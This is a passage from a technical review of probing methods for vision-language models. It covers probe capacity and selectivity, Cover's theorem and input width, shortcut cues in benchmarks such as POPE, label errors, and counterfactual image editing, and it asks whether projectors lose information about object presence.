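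The selectivity test does not transfer neatly to images, though *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, still presents it as the check on probe capacity. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on several vision-language models and added a control task in which they shuffled the labels among the images. With shuffled labels, probe accuracy for LLaVA-NeXT on four-way questions about position fell to between 22.5% and 25.4%, where guessing gives 25%. They took this as support for their probes.

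Shuffling labels across images is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's control task. They give each word a random tag, and because words recur, a probe that memorises the tags can predict them in new sentences. A photograph occurs only once, so no probe can predict a random label on a new one. Held-out accuracy on shuffled labels will therefore be near chance for both a linear probe and an enormous network. The test can detect a leak between training and test images, but not excess capacity. A closer equivalent would give a random label to something that recurs, such as each street corner in a driving simulator, and then test the probe on new pictures of the same corners.

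Another way to expose capacity is to measure how quickly the probe learns. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In their "online" version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, the sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, then use its predictions to shorten the message for the next block. If the probe gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits.

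A probe that needs thousands of examples saves no bits on the labels it has to guess early on, even if it ends up accurate. Suppose half of 6,125 photographs contain dogs, and the probes at two stages both reach 99% accuracy, one after 100 images and the other after 3,000. If both guess until then and their probabilities are well calibrated, encoding the labels takes about 590 bits with the first probe and 3,250 with the second, although their final accuracy is the same.

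Voita and Titov found that accuracy and description length can diverge widely on part-of-speech tags. On the network's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% accurate on random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The online code was still much shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones.

### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

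Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes altogether. If the aim is to measure how much information the vectors contain, they argue, any probe gives a lower bound:

*I*(*Y*; *X*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − *H*_q(*Y* | *X*)

where *H*_q is the loss of probe *q* on new data. The bound falls short of the truth by exactly the average discrepancy between the probe's probabilities and the correct ones, so the better the probe predicts, the tighter the bound. On this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is, and asking whether the vectors encode the property or the probe "just learned the task" makes no sense. A probe can only learn the task from information in its input.

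They also object to control tasks because the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's random tags is a lookup table. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, and memorising is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting*, a 2022 paper, tests a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite, so it questions the assumption that a network's vectors cannot themselves encode what a random task requires.

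The strongest reply to Pimentel and colleagues comes from their own results. They compared BERT's vectors with a simple baseline that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. By the data-processing inequality, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than the baseline's. Yet they estimated less information for BERT than for the baseline on part-of-speech tags in several languages, including Turkish and Tamil, even after choosing the probe for each estimate from 50 trained networks. They attributed this to the difficulty of approximating ideal predictors with limited data. So even very strong probes measure what a classifier can learn from the available examples, which simple probes measure more explicitly.

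Pimentel and colleagues largely concede this. They write that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network, because the network's vectors contain all the information in the sentence. They recommend that future work measure how easily that information can be extracted.

A strong probe also has practical drawbacks. Xu and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a V-information estimate, and the bound grows with the complexity of the predictor family. A complex probe may also solve the task with a computation that the model never performs. Hewitt and Liang saw a possible example when their probe with a hidden layer kept labelling "Systems" as a plural name in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." They suspected that the probe had combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name. Their linear probe made this error much less often. Pimentel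 and colleagues instead treat the same case as an argument for a better probe.

A linear probe can miss information that a representation contains. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3%. When they chose the settings for selectivity, that gap closed (91.0% against 90.5%), but a probe with two hidden layers still did better, at 92.8%. Some of the relevant information was apparently in a form that the simpler probe could not use.

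For vision-language models, the choice of probe should depend on what comes next in the model. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder is followed by a nonlinear projector and 32 language model layers, all of which can rearrange information. These later parts might still use information that a linear probe on the encoder's output fails to detect, so a claim that the output lacks information about the object needs a stronger probe, preferably one that reads all the patches. If the linear probe succeeds, no stronger probe is needed to show that the information is present.

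### Identical probes with different capacity

Using a linear probe at every stage does not make the stages comparable, because the vectors differ in width. In LLaVA-1.5, they have 1,024 numbers at the encoder and 4,096 after the projector.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what this means for memorisation. Take *p* points in *N* dimensions, with no special alignment among them, and label each one "present" or "absent" by tossing a coin. Cover's theorem gives the probability that a linear classifier through the origin can separate the two groups perfectly:

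*P* = (1/2^(*p*−1)) Σ C(*p* − 1, *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *N* − 1

where C(*p* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *p* − 1. This is the same as the probability that *p* − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than *N* heads. When *p* is twice *N*, it is exactly one half. With widths in the thousands the change is abrupt: slightly fewer images than 2*N* and the classifier almost always succeeds, slightly more and it almost always fails. The probe's intercept adds one more dimension, which hardly matters here.

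Li, Zhou and colleagues trained their dog probes on 6,125 images. Tossing a coin 6,124 times gives about 3,062 heads, with a standard deviation of 39. At a width of 4,096, the probability of getting fewer heads than the width is practically 1, so a linear probe could typically fit 6,125 random labels without error. The probability is practically 0 at a width of 1,024, so a probe of that width typically could not. The approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of lecture notes, gives the same results.

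| Input to the linear probe | Width | Random labels it can typically fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP-2's Q-Former, 32 vectors averaged | 768 | about 1,536 |
| LLaVA-1.5's encoder, patches averaged | 1,024 | about 2,048 |
| LLaVA-1.5's projector or language model, one averaged or single token | 4,096 | about 8,192 |
| BLIP-2's Q-Former, 32 vectors concatenated | 24,576 | about 49,152 |

Theodoridis and colleagues trained each presence probe on 800 images, and inside the language model the probe's input had 4,096 dimensions. With fewer images than dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels, as long as the images' input vectors are linearly independent. Perfect accuracy on the training images at these wider stages is therefore no evidence that the input encodes object presence. The researchers were right to report only accuracy on images from a town that was not in the training data.

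A probe trained on random labels gets 50% on held-out images at any width. With real labels, the extra width may raise held-out accuracy by giving the probe more features to combine. But it may also lower accuracy, because when many directions separate the training images perfectly, the probe may end up with one that partly reflects chance patterns in those images. A difference of a few points between the encoder and the projector might therefore come from the change in width alone.

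A probe's capacity can also be smaller than the width of its input suggests, because real vectors tend to vary along far fewer directions than they have numbers. The original LLaVA's projector was a single matrix *A*, so the average of the projected vectors is *A**x*, where *x* is the average of the encoder's vectors. A linear probe *w* on the projected average computes *w* · (*A**x*), which equals (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *x*, a linear probe on the encoder's average. The projected average has 4,096 numbers but varies in at most 1,024 dimensions, and any information a linear probe can find in it was already available to a linear probe before the projector. LLaVA-1.5's projector applies a nonlinear function to each patch before the averaging, so neither limit holds for it.

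### Making stages comparable

Several remedies exist, and they work best in combination:

- **Match the widths.** A researcher can reduce the vectors at every stage to the same number of dimensions, say 512, either by keeping the directions along which the training images vary most or by using a random projection. This equalises capacity, but it might throw out a faint signal from a small object.
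- **Tune the weight penalty separately at each stage**, using validation images. A single setting could be too loose for 4,096 inputs and too strict for 1,024. Hewitt and Liang's device of limiting the rank of the weight matrix is no use here, because a yes-or-no probe has only one row of weights and its rank is already 1.
- **Vary the capacity and plot the result.** Accuracy as a function of training-set size, input width or number of hidden units shows whether a gap between stages is stable. If the projector trails the encoder with 500 training images and catches up with 5,000, the information was still there and was merely harder to learn.
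- **Report how well the probe fits shuffled training labels.** A perfect fit at one stage and a poor fit at another shows that the two probes had different room to memorise, something that held-out scores on shuffled labels conceal.
- **Compare with an untrained network.** Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on a version of ELMo whose context layers had random weights, against 97.2% for ELMo's first trained layer. The training of those layers could claim credit for less than one point.
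- **Use a probe with nothing to tune.** The difference between the average vector for images with a dog and the average for images without one is already a direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* uses such directions for a question about language models. That 2026 paper compares them with random directions and with directions from shuffled labels, and measures each score against the spread of its control, since the two kinds of control differed more in their spread than in their averages.

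None of these helps if the probes at two stages receive different kinds of input. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B for whether a video was running forwards or backwards. At the encoder and the projector, the probes received features that were pooled over space but kept the order of frames, and reached 73.1% and 71.3%. In the language model, the probes received only the last visual token, and reached 66.2% at layer 3. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of figures. They rely instead on the fall within the language model, from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18, where the probe stayed the same. Even that fall may not mean the information was lost, because it may have moved from the last visual token to other positions.

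### The last token's final state

The debate over linear and nonlinear probes mostly does not apply at the end of the model. The language model normalises the last token's final state and passes it straight to the linear language-model head, so no later layer could decode a nonlinear encoding. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that information a linear probe cannot find at this point cannot influence the model's output.

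This is correct for a choice between two words, because the head's choice is itself a linear classification of the final state. With more than two words, there can be exceptions. The number *v* is +1 or −1 when there is a dog and 0 when there is none. If the head had a row for "Yes" that rises with *v* and another for "yes" that falls with it, the model could answer correctly in all three cases, although no single boundary separates dog from no dog. That arrangement would be odd, and a linear probe that fails on the final state is still good evidence that the state contains nothing the model can use to answer.

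This applies only to a probe that reads just the last token. Theodoridis and colleagues' probe also received the average of the image tokens. The final states of those tokens don't affect the answer, so the probe could succeed on evidence unavailable to the head.

The accuracy of a linear probe on the last token's final state also estimates how well the model could answer if someone replaced only the "Yes" and "No" rows of its output head and adjusted the cut-off. This accuracy has to be measured on held-out images, because 4,096 weights are enough to memorise thousands of training examples here too.

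## How do the chosen images and objects change the result?

A probe can be accurate on held-out photographs without detecting the labeled object. Forks usually lie on tables, so a table helps predict a fork, and training uses any clue that lowers the loss. The available clues depend on the photographs, the objects and, at some stages of the model, the question.

### Forks and tables

Suppose a researcher collects equal numbers of photographs with and without a fork. A dining table appears in 80% of those with a fork and 20% of those without. A probe that predicts a fork whenever it finds a table scores 80%. Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, because tables predict forks just as well there. If the researcher edits the photographs that show both a table and a fork, removing only the fork, the probe still predicts a fork in every edited image,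 so its accuracy on them is 0%.

Real probes probably combine clues from the scene, such as a table, with some evidence of the object itself. Suppose the table predicts a fork correctly 80% of the time, and the vector also contains a faint sign of the fork that is right 75% of the time whether or not there is a table. Logistic regression adds the two, moving the score up or down by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the table and ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for the sign of the fork. When they disagree, the prediction follows the table, so this probe makes exactly the same predictions as one that reads only the table, and it also scores 80%.

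An accuracy curve can hide a fault in this way. If the projector completely destroyed the sign of the fork, accuracy would still be 80% both before and after the projector. The probe's held-out loss would show the change, because the linear V-information would fall from about 0.40 bits to 0.28 bits. Plotting the loss next to the accuracy takes no extra work.

The researcher can also sort the test photographs into four groups (fork and table, fork only, table only, neither) and give each group equal weight. The probe that reads only the table then scores 50%. But this works only for clues that somebody has thought of and annotated, and some are hard to guess.

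Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a huge collection of web images for ones where a vision-language model reports an object that is not there. They started one search from descriptions written by a language model, and another from artificial images that they optimised until the vision-language model answered "Yes" while a separate object detector found nothing. Across 380 objects and three models, they found more than 950,000 such images, in over 19,000 clusters of similar pictures. Some clusters have an obvious link to the object, such as fireboats for "water cannon" and sheet music for "cello", but others do not, such as beads for "leopard" or cartoon frogs for "dam". They studied the models' answers and trained no probes, but a probe on the models' internal vectors could pick up the same associations.

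A probe's shortcuts are especially misleading if the model shares them. Li, Du and colleagues counted the objects that four early models invented in captions of photographs with a dining table. On average, about 60% of the invented objects in an image were among the ten that appear most often with dining tables in MSCOCO. A probe that relies on tables would fail on many of the same photographs as the model. A researcher might then blame the encoder for losing information that the probe never learned to use.

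### POPE's three ways of choosing absent objects

POPE's three sets of questions use the same 500 photographs and the same 1,500 questions about present objects. They differ only in the absent objects:

- In the random setting, the three absent objects for each photograph come from a random draw among the kinds without an annotation there.
- In the popular setting, they are the three kinds most common in the whole collection that this photograph lacks.
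- In the adversarial setting, they are the three absent kinds that most often appear together with the objects in this photograph.

A fork probe that detects only tables still scores 80% in the random setting, because about 20% of the photographs without a fork show a table, as before. In the adversarial setting, most of the photographs without a fork show tables, cups and knives. If every photograph without a fork shows a table, the probe is wrong on all of them and right on 80% of the photographs with a fork, so it scores 40% overall.

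The popular setting draws its absent objects from a handful of very common categories, so it supplies few or no absent examples for most of MSCOCO's 80 categories. It can hardly test a probe for forks, for example, because a fork would be chosen only if the photograph already contained nearly all the more common objects.

Training on adversarial photographs does not remove the shortcut either. If all the training photographs without a fork show a table, but only 80% of those with a fork do, then a missing table becomes a sign of a fork. A probe using only this clue would score 60% on similar photographs.

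Vision-language models are less accurate in the adversarial setting than in the random one, almost entirely because they more often say that absent objects are present. In the results of Li, Du and colleagues, the accuracy of InstructBLIP, a model with a Q-Former, fell from 88.7% in the random setting to 81.4% in the popular setting and 74.4% in the adversarial setting. Its accuracy on present objects stayed between 93% and 94%, so its accuracy on absent objects must have fallen from about 84% to 69% to 55%.

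This order of difficulty need not hold for an encoder. In Jing and colleagues' zero-shot test, CLIP was least accurate in the random setting (83.3%) and more accurate in the adversarial (86.0%) and popular (87.3%) settings. Li, Du and colleagues designed the settings around the tendencies of models trained on instructions based largely on MSCOCO, and CLIP had no such training. A probe trained on MSCOCO photographs might still acquire those tendencies, since they reflect patterns in the collection.

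Some absent objects can be much harder for models to reject than those in POPE. For a benchmark called DASH-B, Augustin and colleagues took photographs that had fooled two models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and had two people confirm that the object was absent. This left 1,341 photographs covering 70 kinds of object. Three other open models correctly answered "No" for about 96% of POPE's absent objects but only 49% of DASH-B's. Because the photographs were chosen for having fooled other models, this result is not an estimate of how often models hallucinate in everyday use. They would still be a demanding test for a probe that relies on the scene to guess which objects are present.

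### Wrong labels

POPE takes its labels from MSCOCO, whose annotators were meant to mark every instance of the 80 kinds of object. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all of POPE's photographs and agree on a label of "Yes", "No" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| POPE's label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" (the same in all settings) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
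| "No", popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the wrong "Yes" labels came from similar or related objects. Annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Most of the wrong "No" labels came from objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. The adversarial setting has more doubtful "No" labels than the random one, probably because an object that usually belongs in a scene is more likely to be there.

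Because of these errors, a perfect detector would agree with about 95% of POPE's labels in the random setting and 94% in the adversarial one, once the ambiguous questions are removed. A probe that scores clearly higher has probably learned the annotators' habits, such as calling scooters motorcycles. It could learn them because its training labels usually come from MSCOCO too.

Correcting the labels also leaves the "Yes" and "No" answers unbalanced. The random setting then has 1,159 questions with the answer "Yes" and 1,615 with "No", so always answering "No" scores 58%. Neuhaus and Hein therefore warn that accuracy on the corrected set needs to be interpreted with care. The corrections also nearly doubled most models' false "Yes" answers in the random setting. For InternVL2.5-26B they rose from 60 to 111, because many of its wrong answers about objects such as scooters had counted as correct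 in POPE.

The labels are least reliable where the model and the annotators disagree. Augustin and colleagues checked 137 POPE questions on which the model PaliGemma had supposedly hallucinated. The object was present in 25.5% and 22.6% were ambiguous, leaving about half as clear hallucinations. They also checked a sample of the images that their own search had found for PaliGemma using an automatic detector instead of human annotation, and 5.2% of these contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Anyone testing a probe on a model's hallucinations should therefore recheck those images first.

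Scores can change a lot when software supplies the object labels. Li, Du and colleagues rebuilt POPE by replacing the annotations with the output of a segmentation tool, which outlines and names objects automatically. InstructBLIP's accuracy in the adversarial setting fell from 74.4% to 62.5%, although the three models they compared ranked in the same order. They attribute such falls to the tool's finer categories.

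### Making an object disappear

Counterfactual images prevent a probe from using the scene as a shortcut, because they remove the fork but keep the table. Each of the three common ways to make them can introduce another cue for the probe to learn instead of the object's presence.

**Black masks** are the simplest way to hide an object. Li, Zhou and colleagues covered objects with black rectangles, using MSCOCO's annotated bounding boxes, and had people check that the objects were no longer visible. A probe trained on such images as its "absent" examples could score perfectly by detecting black rectangles. Li, Zhou and colleagues avoided this by training on ordinary photographs and using masked ones only for testing. But a large black area may still push the averaged vector far from anything in the training set, which could raise or lower the probe's score for reasons unrelated to the dog.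 One control is to add a rectangle of the same size to photographs in which the dog remains visible. If the probe predicts "absent" for these as well, it is reacting to the rectangle.

**Inpainting** replaces the object with a plausible background generated by an image model. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes a set of driving scenes with each object removed in turn, and argues for inpainting over colour fills and blurring. A realistic edit stays closer to the images the model being tested was trained on, so a change in its output is more likely to reflect the missing object than an unnatural-looking image.

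However, the edits leave subtler traces. In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) removed objects from POPE's 500 photographs to make 1,727 edited ones. They used an automatic tool to outline each object, widened the outline slightly and filled it in. This often left shadows, afterimages or fragments, and they note that both people and machines can infer from a leftover tail that there was a cat. Human annotators therefore sorted the results and repaired the poor ones by hand. Some newer tools also remove an object's effects outside the outline. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports using one such tool, ObjectClear, which can erase shadows, reflections and glare, but still discarding edits that kept the red glare of a removed car's taillights.

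*CrimEdit* (2025), a paper on object removal, reports that ordinary inpainting models often put unwanted random objects inside the mask. An inpainted photograph labeled "fork absent" might therefore contain a new fork.

Even a flawless-looking edit may have a texture that a probe can detect. If every "absent" image has passed through an inpainting model and no "present" image has, the probe can separate the two classes by texture alone. Removing some other object from the "present" photographs puts the same texture in both classes. Another check is to repeat the test with a different editing tool. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this in a study of image descriptions. Its main edits came from a diffusion model, and the check used a generative adversarial network to remove the same objects again, which gave 1,306 new scenes. The main patterns remained. A probe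 could be checked the same way by training it on one tool's edits and testing it on the other's.

**Simulation** avoids editing. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered each street scene with and without a pedestrian or a traffic barrel, so the simulator drew the shadows correctly. However, all the images look artificial, and Qwen3-VL described one of the scenes as a screenshot from a video game. Textures and materials also vary less than in real streets, which may make an object easier to pick out. The artificial look can't help a probe separate the classes, since both have it, but it limits how far the result applies to photographs. On 168 real street images, the pedestrian probes' accuracy ranged from 82% to 98% across the models.

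| Method | What a probe could learn instead | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black mask | the rectangle | a rectangle elsewhere in "present" images |
| Inpainting | leftover shadows and fragments, or the fill's texture | removing a different object from "present" images; a second editing tool |
| Simulation | features that separate the classes only in simulated scenes | real photographs |

Counterfactual images also allow stricter scoring. Moon and colleagues measure how often a model answers correctly both before and after an object is removed, and call this "true understanding". They designed the measure for answers, but it suits probes equally well. A probe that always predicts "present", or one that relies only on the table, scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but 0% on this measure, where random guessing scores 25%. Moon and colleagues also count how often the answer changes for objects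 that the edit did not touch. The equivalent test for probes is to run a table probe on the photographs before and after the forks are removed. If its prediction changes, the edit has affected more than the fork.

Researchers should keep each original image and its edited copies together when splitting the data into training and test sets. BEAF has more than three copies per photograph on average, and a probe could otherwise recognise a kitchen in a test image from a copy in the training set.

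### Which objects, and how large?

Li, Zhou and colleagues trained their dog probe on thousands of images, but dogs may not be typical objects. Dogs are common in photographs, they often stand in the foreground, and web captions mention them, so a result for dogs might not hold for other objects, such as forks.

Testing many kinds of object at once is more representative, but researchers usually do it in a way that changes the task. Jing and colleagues tested LLaVA's projector on three collections in which each image has a single label for its main subject. Most of those subjects are prominent, so the test provides little evidence about less prominent objects, such as a fork at the edge of a table. Backgrounds can also reveal the label. Augustin and colleagues took 100 of their 380 kinds of object from an earlier benchmark of images in which ImageNet classifiers report an absent object.

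Average accuracy over many kinds of object can hide large differences between them. If people appear in half the photographs and toasters in 1%, the average over images mostly reflects accuracy on people. Reporting accuracy separately for each object, with the number of test images, avoids this.

The size of the object also matters. For their benchmark of masked photographs, Li, Zhou and colleagues chose objects that covered between 5% and 25% of the image, to avoid trivial masks on unimportant objects and masks that hid too much of the scene. On LLaVA-1.5's grid of 576 patches, that is roughly 29 to 144 patches, enough to clearly affect an average over the patches. Results from such a test do not carry over to objects that cover one or two patches.

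Comparisons between objects of different sizes are also hard to interpret. Theodoridis and colleagues found that probes detected distant pedestrians better than distant traffic barrels. At 30 metres the barrel covered 34 × 43 pixels, about a third of the pedestrian's area. They suggest size as one explanation and the greater number of pedestrians in the models' training data as another. Rendering both objects at the same pixel size would help separate these explanations. Small objects in photographs pose a further problem because annotators miss them most often.

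### Test sets that contain only absent objects

On a test set such as the 177 masked dog photographs of Li, Zhou and colleagues, accuracy is the same as the true negative rate:

true negative rate = TN / (TN + FP)

where TN is the number of images that the probe correctly calls "absent" and FP the number that it wrongly calls "present". A probe that always predicts "absent" scores 100%. Such images are still useful, because they are where hallucinations would occur, but the score belongs next to the true positive rate, the share of images with a dog that the probe gets right. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 50% for any constant answer.

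The proportion of absent objects varies widely between test sets, and with it the score for always answering "No":

| Test set | Score for always answering "No" |
| --- | --- |
| POPE | 50% |
| POPE random setting, labels corrected by Neuhaus and Hein | 58% |
| BEAF, from Moon and colleagues | 68% |
| Pascal VOC set with one present and three absent objects per image | 75% |
| Masked dogs, from Li, Zhou and colleagues | 100% |

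A single rate can mislead when comparing vision-language models. Augustin and colleagues tested two models with the same language model but different encoders on images that had made other models hallucinate. On average, the model with CLIP gave a false "Yes" for 60% of these images, and the one with SigLIP, a similar encoder, for 43%. The SigLIP model also recognised fewer of the objects that were present (77% against 83%), so part of the reason for its lower false-"Yes" rate may be that it answers "No" more often.

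Moving a probe's cut-off has the same effect. Researchers can compare probes without choosing a cut-off by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with the object scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. AUC requires both kinds of image, so researchers can't calculate it from the masked dogs alone.

### What the question gives away

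A probe for a single object cannot learn anything from the question if the question is the same for every image. But when one probe covers many objects and its input includes text positions or the last token, those positions can encode the object's name, and the name alone may predict the answer.

POPE shows how strong this clue can be. Suppose that 250 of its 500 photographs contain a person and 5 contain a toaster. In the random setting, each object missing from a photograph has about a 4% chance of being chosen for one of that photograph's three questions about absent objects. The correct answer to "Is there a person?" is then "No" about 10 times and "Yes" up to 250 times. For the toaster, it is "No" about 20 times and "Yes" at most 5 times. A probe that ignores the image and has learned only these frequencies would do very well.

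In the popular setting, the object's name gives a different clue. Every photograph without people has "person" as one of its absent objects, so "Yes" and "No" are about equally common for questions about a person, and the name doesn't help predict the answer. Toasters are too rare to be chosen as absent objects, so the answer to every question about a toaster is "Yes". A probe that learned from the random setting that "toaster" means "No" would get all of these questions wrong.

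This kind of leakage can distort an accuracy curve. A probe on the encoder has no access to the object's name, but attention can carry the name to the last token from the first layer of the language model onwards. Accuracy might then jump in the early layers because of the name, and the jump could be mistaken for information arriving from the image.

A good control is to run the model on the same questions with a blank image, save the states and train a new probe on them with the original labels. Because the image is always the same, this probe's accuracy must come from the questions. If it scores 78% and the probe with real images scores 85%, the photographs have added 7 points, and comparing 85% with a chance level of 50% would greatly overstate their contribution. Leaving the image out is another option, but this shortens the input, and the model may refuse to answer without an image.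 Pairing each question with an unrelated photograph keeps the input in its usual form, though a probe could still learn from the photographs which scenes the collection contains.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, used runs without an image to label whether a model's answer relied on the image. They studied questions about medical images and university subjects, which models often answer confidently even without the image. They asked each question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image a "mirage". If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer given with the image as genuine use of the image. They then trained probes on the internal states of Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to predict this label.

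To limit clues in the wording, they had a language model rephrase each question four times and kept pairs of versions, about the same image, that received opposite labels. They also trained a simple text classifier on the written answers. Without the pairing, this classifier reached about 81% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, while linear probes on the main sequence of layer states reached only 73% for Ovis and 65% for Qwen. With the pairing, the text classifier fell to 58% and 55%, and the probes scored slightly higher, at 65% and 58%. The gap was larger on questions about radiology images, where linear probes reached 75% and 72% and the text classifier reached 62% and 59%.

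Their most accurate probes used the difference between the states with and without the image, and reached up to 98%. This figure should be read with caution because, under the labelling rule, the run without an image contains an explicit refusal for one class and an ordinary answer for the other. A probe that receives states from both runs can probably detect the refusal, which is enough to reproduce the label.

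Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal for mirages in the encoder or the projector. For the matched pairs this had to happen, because both members have the same image and so the same encoder output. The result is therefore no evidence about whether encoders represent objects, and they describe their evidence as correlational. Their method can still be applied to object presence, especially the matched questions and the text-only baseline.

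They also propose measuring how much a model can get from the question alone by comparing the log-probability of the correct answer after the question, without the image, with its log-probability after an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the question raised the log-probability by 1.20 on average on MMMU-Pro and lowered it by 0.41 on the radiology questions. The same calculation on POPE would show which object names make the right answer more likely without an image.

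### A checklist for the test set

- Include images with and without the object, and report the true positive and true negative rates separately.
- Take some of the absent examples from scenes where the object usually appears.
- Add counterfactual pairs, and count a pair as correct only if the probe is right on both images.
- Put any trace of editing in both classes, and keep an original and its copies on the same side of the split.
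- Have two people check the labels, remove the ambiguous cases and recalculate the score for a constant answer.
- Test several kinds of object, and report the accuracy, typical size and number of images for each.
- If the probe's input includes text positions, give each object as many "Yes" as "No" questions and train a control probe on blank images.

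## Is object presence lost in the projector?

Several studies have compared probes before and after LLaVA-style projectors and found small losses. There is less evidence on projectors that compress the image, such as the Q-Former, and it mostly concerns properties other than object presence.

### Probes on either side of LLaVA's projector

Jing and colleagues compared linear probes before and after the projector in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny images from 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

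| Collection | Before the projector | After the projector | Relative rise in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.27% | 96.15% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.78% | 81.02% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 71.97% | 70.83% | 4% |

On CIFAR-10, whose standard test set has 10,000 images, the difference is 12 images. Jing and colleagues conclude that the projector preserves visual features well. They frame the test in terms of V-information, which depends on the probe's loss, but they report accuracies. A projector can make a probe less certain without changing many of its answers, so the losses might show a larger effect.

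*Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) found a similar pattern in video models, using linear probes to identify which of four directions an object was moving in. The probes were 99.8% accurate on the encoder's output and 96.5% accurate on the projector's. The error rate rose from 0.2% to 3.5%, a much steeper increase than on CIFAR, but the probes could still almost always identify the direction. The paper therefore looks for the cause of the models' wrong answers in the language model.

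### What whole-image classification leaves untested

In CIFAR and ImageNet, every image belongs to one of the classes, so the probe never has to decide that an object is absent. The main subject is also usually prominent.

A simple model shows how much object size can matter. Suppose each patch that shows the object has a signal of 1 along some direction, all other patches have 0, and every patch has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the *k* patches where the object would be can tell "present" from "absent" with accuracy Φ(√*k*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the projector doubles the noise, the accuracy becomes Φ(√*k*/4).

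| Patches the object covers | Before the projector | After the projector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 576 (the whole image) | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 9 | 93% | 77% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% |

A probe on CIFAR would show no change here, even though the projector had made small objects much harder to detect. This classifier is also given the location where the object would be. Without that information, a probe on the average of all 576 patches would do worse on small objects at both stages.

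Theodoridis and colleagues tested presence in simulated street scenes. In all six models they probed, counting two training variants of one model separately, presence was well encoded from the middle layers of the vision encoder through the last layer of the language model. The projector lies between those points, so it did not remove this information. The projectors ranged from 12.6 million parameters in InternVL3.5 to 436 million in Ovis2.5. The Ovis2.5 projector converts each patch vector into probabilities over a learned "visual vocabulary" and outputs the weighted average of that vocabulary's vectors. None of the six models has a Q-Former. The presence signal weakened with distance throughout the model, so the difficulty with distant pedestrians is already present in the encoder.

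### Can the language model read what the probe reads?

A probe learns its direction from thousands of labelled images, whereas the language model must process the projected vectors with its existing weights. The projector could therefore preserve evidence of a dog in a form that a probe can detect but the language model uses poorly.

Jing and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch by comparing the projected image features with the language model's word vectors for a caption of the same image. On MSCOCO, the cosine similarity was 0.03 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and 0.04 for the larger one. On another dataset with much longer captions, it was 0.05 and 0.06. These values are very low, since two random vectors of 4,096 numbers have a cosine similarity of about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.016. This suggests that poor alignment may be one cause of hallucination.

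This argument is weak, because a language model trained on projected image vectors can learn to use them even if they don't resemble words. The larger LLaVA answered 91.3% of the questions in POPE's random setting correctly, despite a similarity of 0.04. The argument would be stronger if images with lower similarity produced more hallucinations, but the averages can't show whether they do.

*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) adds a training objective that keeps the language model's internal image representations close to a reference. Using either the encoder's raw output or the projector's output as the reference generally improved results on vision-heavy benchmarks, but the raw output worked better. The paper suggests that the projected features may preserve less visual information. In another experiment, feeding raw encoder features directly into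 the language model's middle layers disrupted its processing, which the paper attributes to the features' poor alignment with language. If these explanations are right, the projector loses some visual detail but makes the rest usable by the language model. The benchmarks cover many other skills, so it is unknown how much of the lost detail concerns object presence.

### How a Q-Former works

A Q-Former turns however many vectors the encoder produces into a fixed number, which is 32 in BLIP-2. It is a transformer with 188 million parameters, about nine times as many as LLaVA-1.5's projector, and it works as follows:

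1. It starts from 32 query vectors of 768 numbers each. These are parameters that the model learned in training, so they are the same for every image.
2. In every block, the queries exchange information with one another through self-attention.
3. In every other block, they also gather information from the image through cross-attention. Query *i* has a current state *z*ᵢ, and the encoder's output at position *j* is *v*ⱼ. The query gives each position the weight

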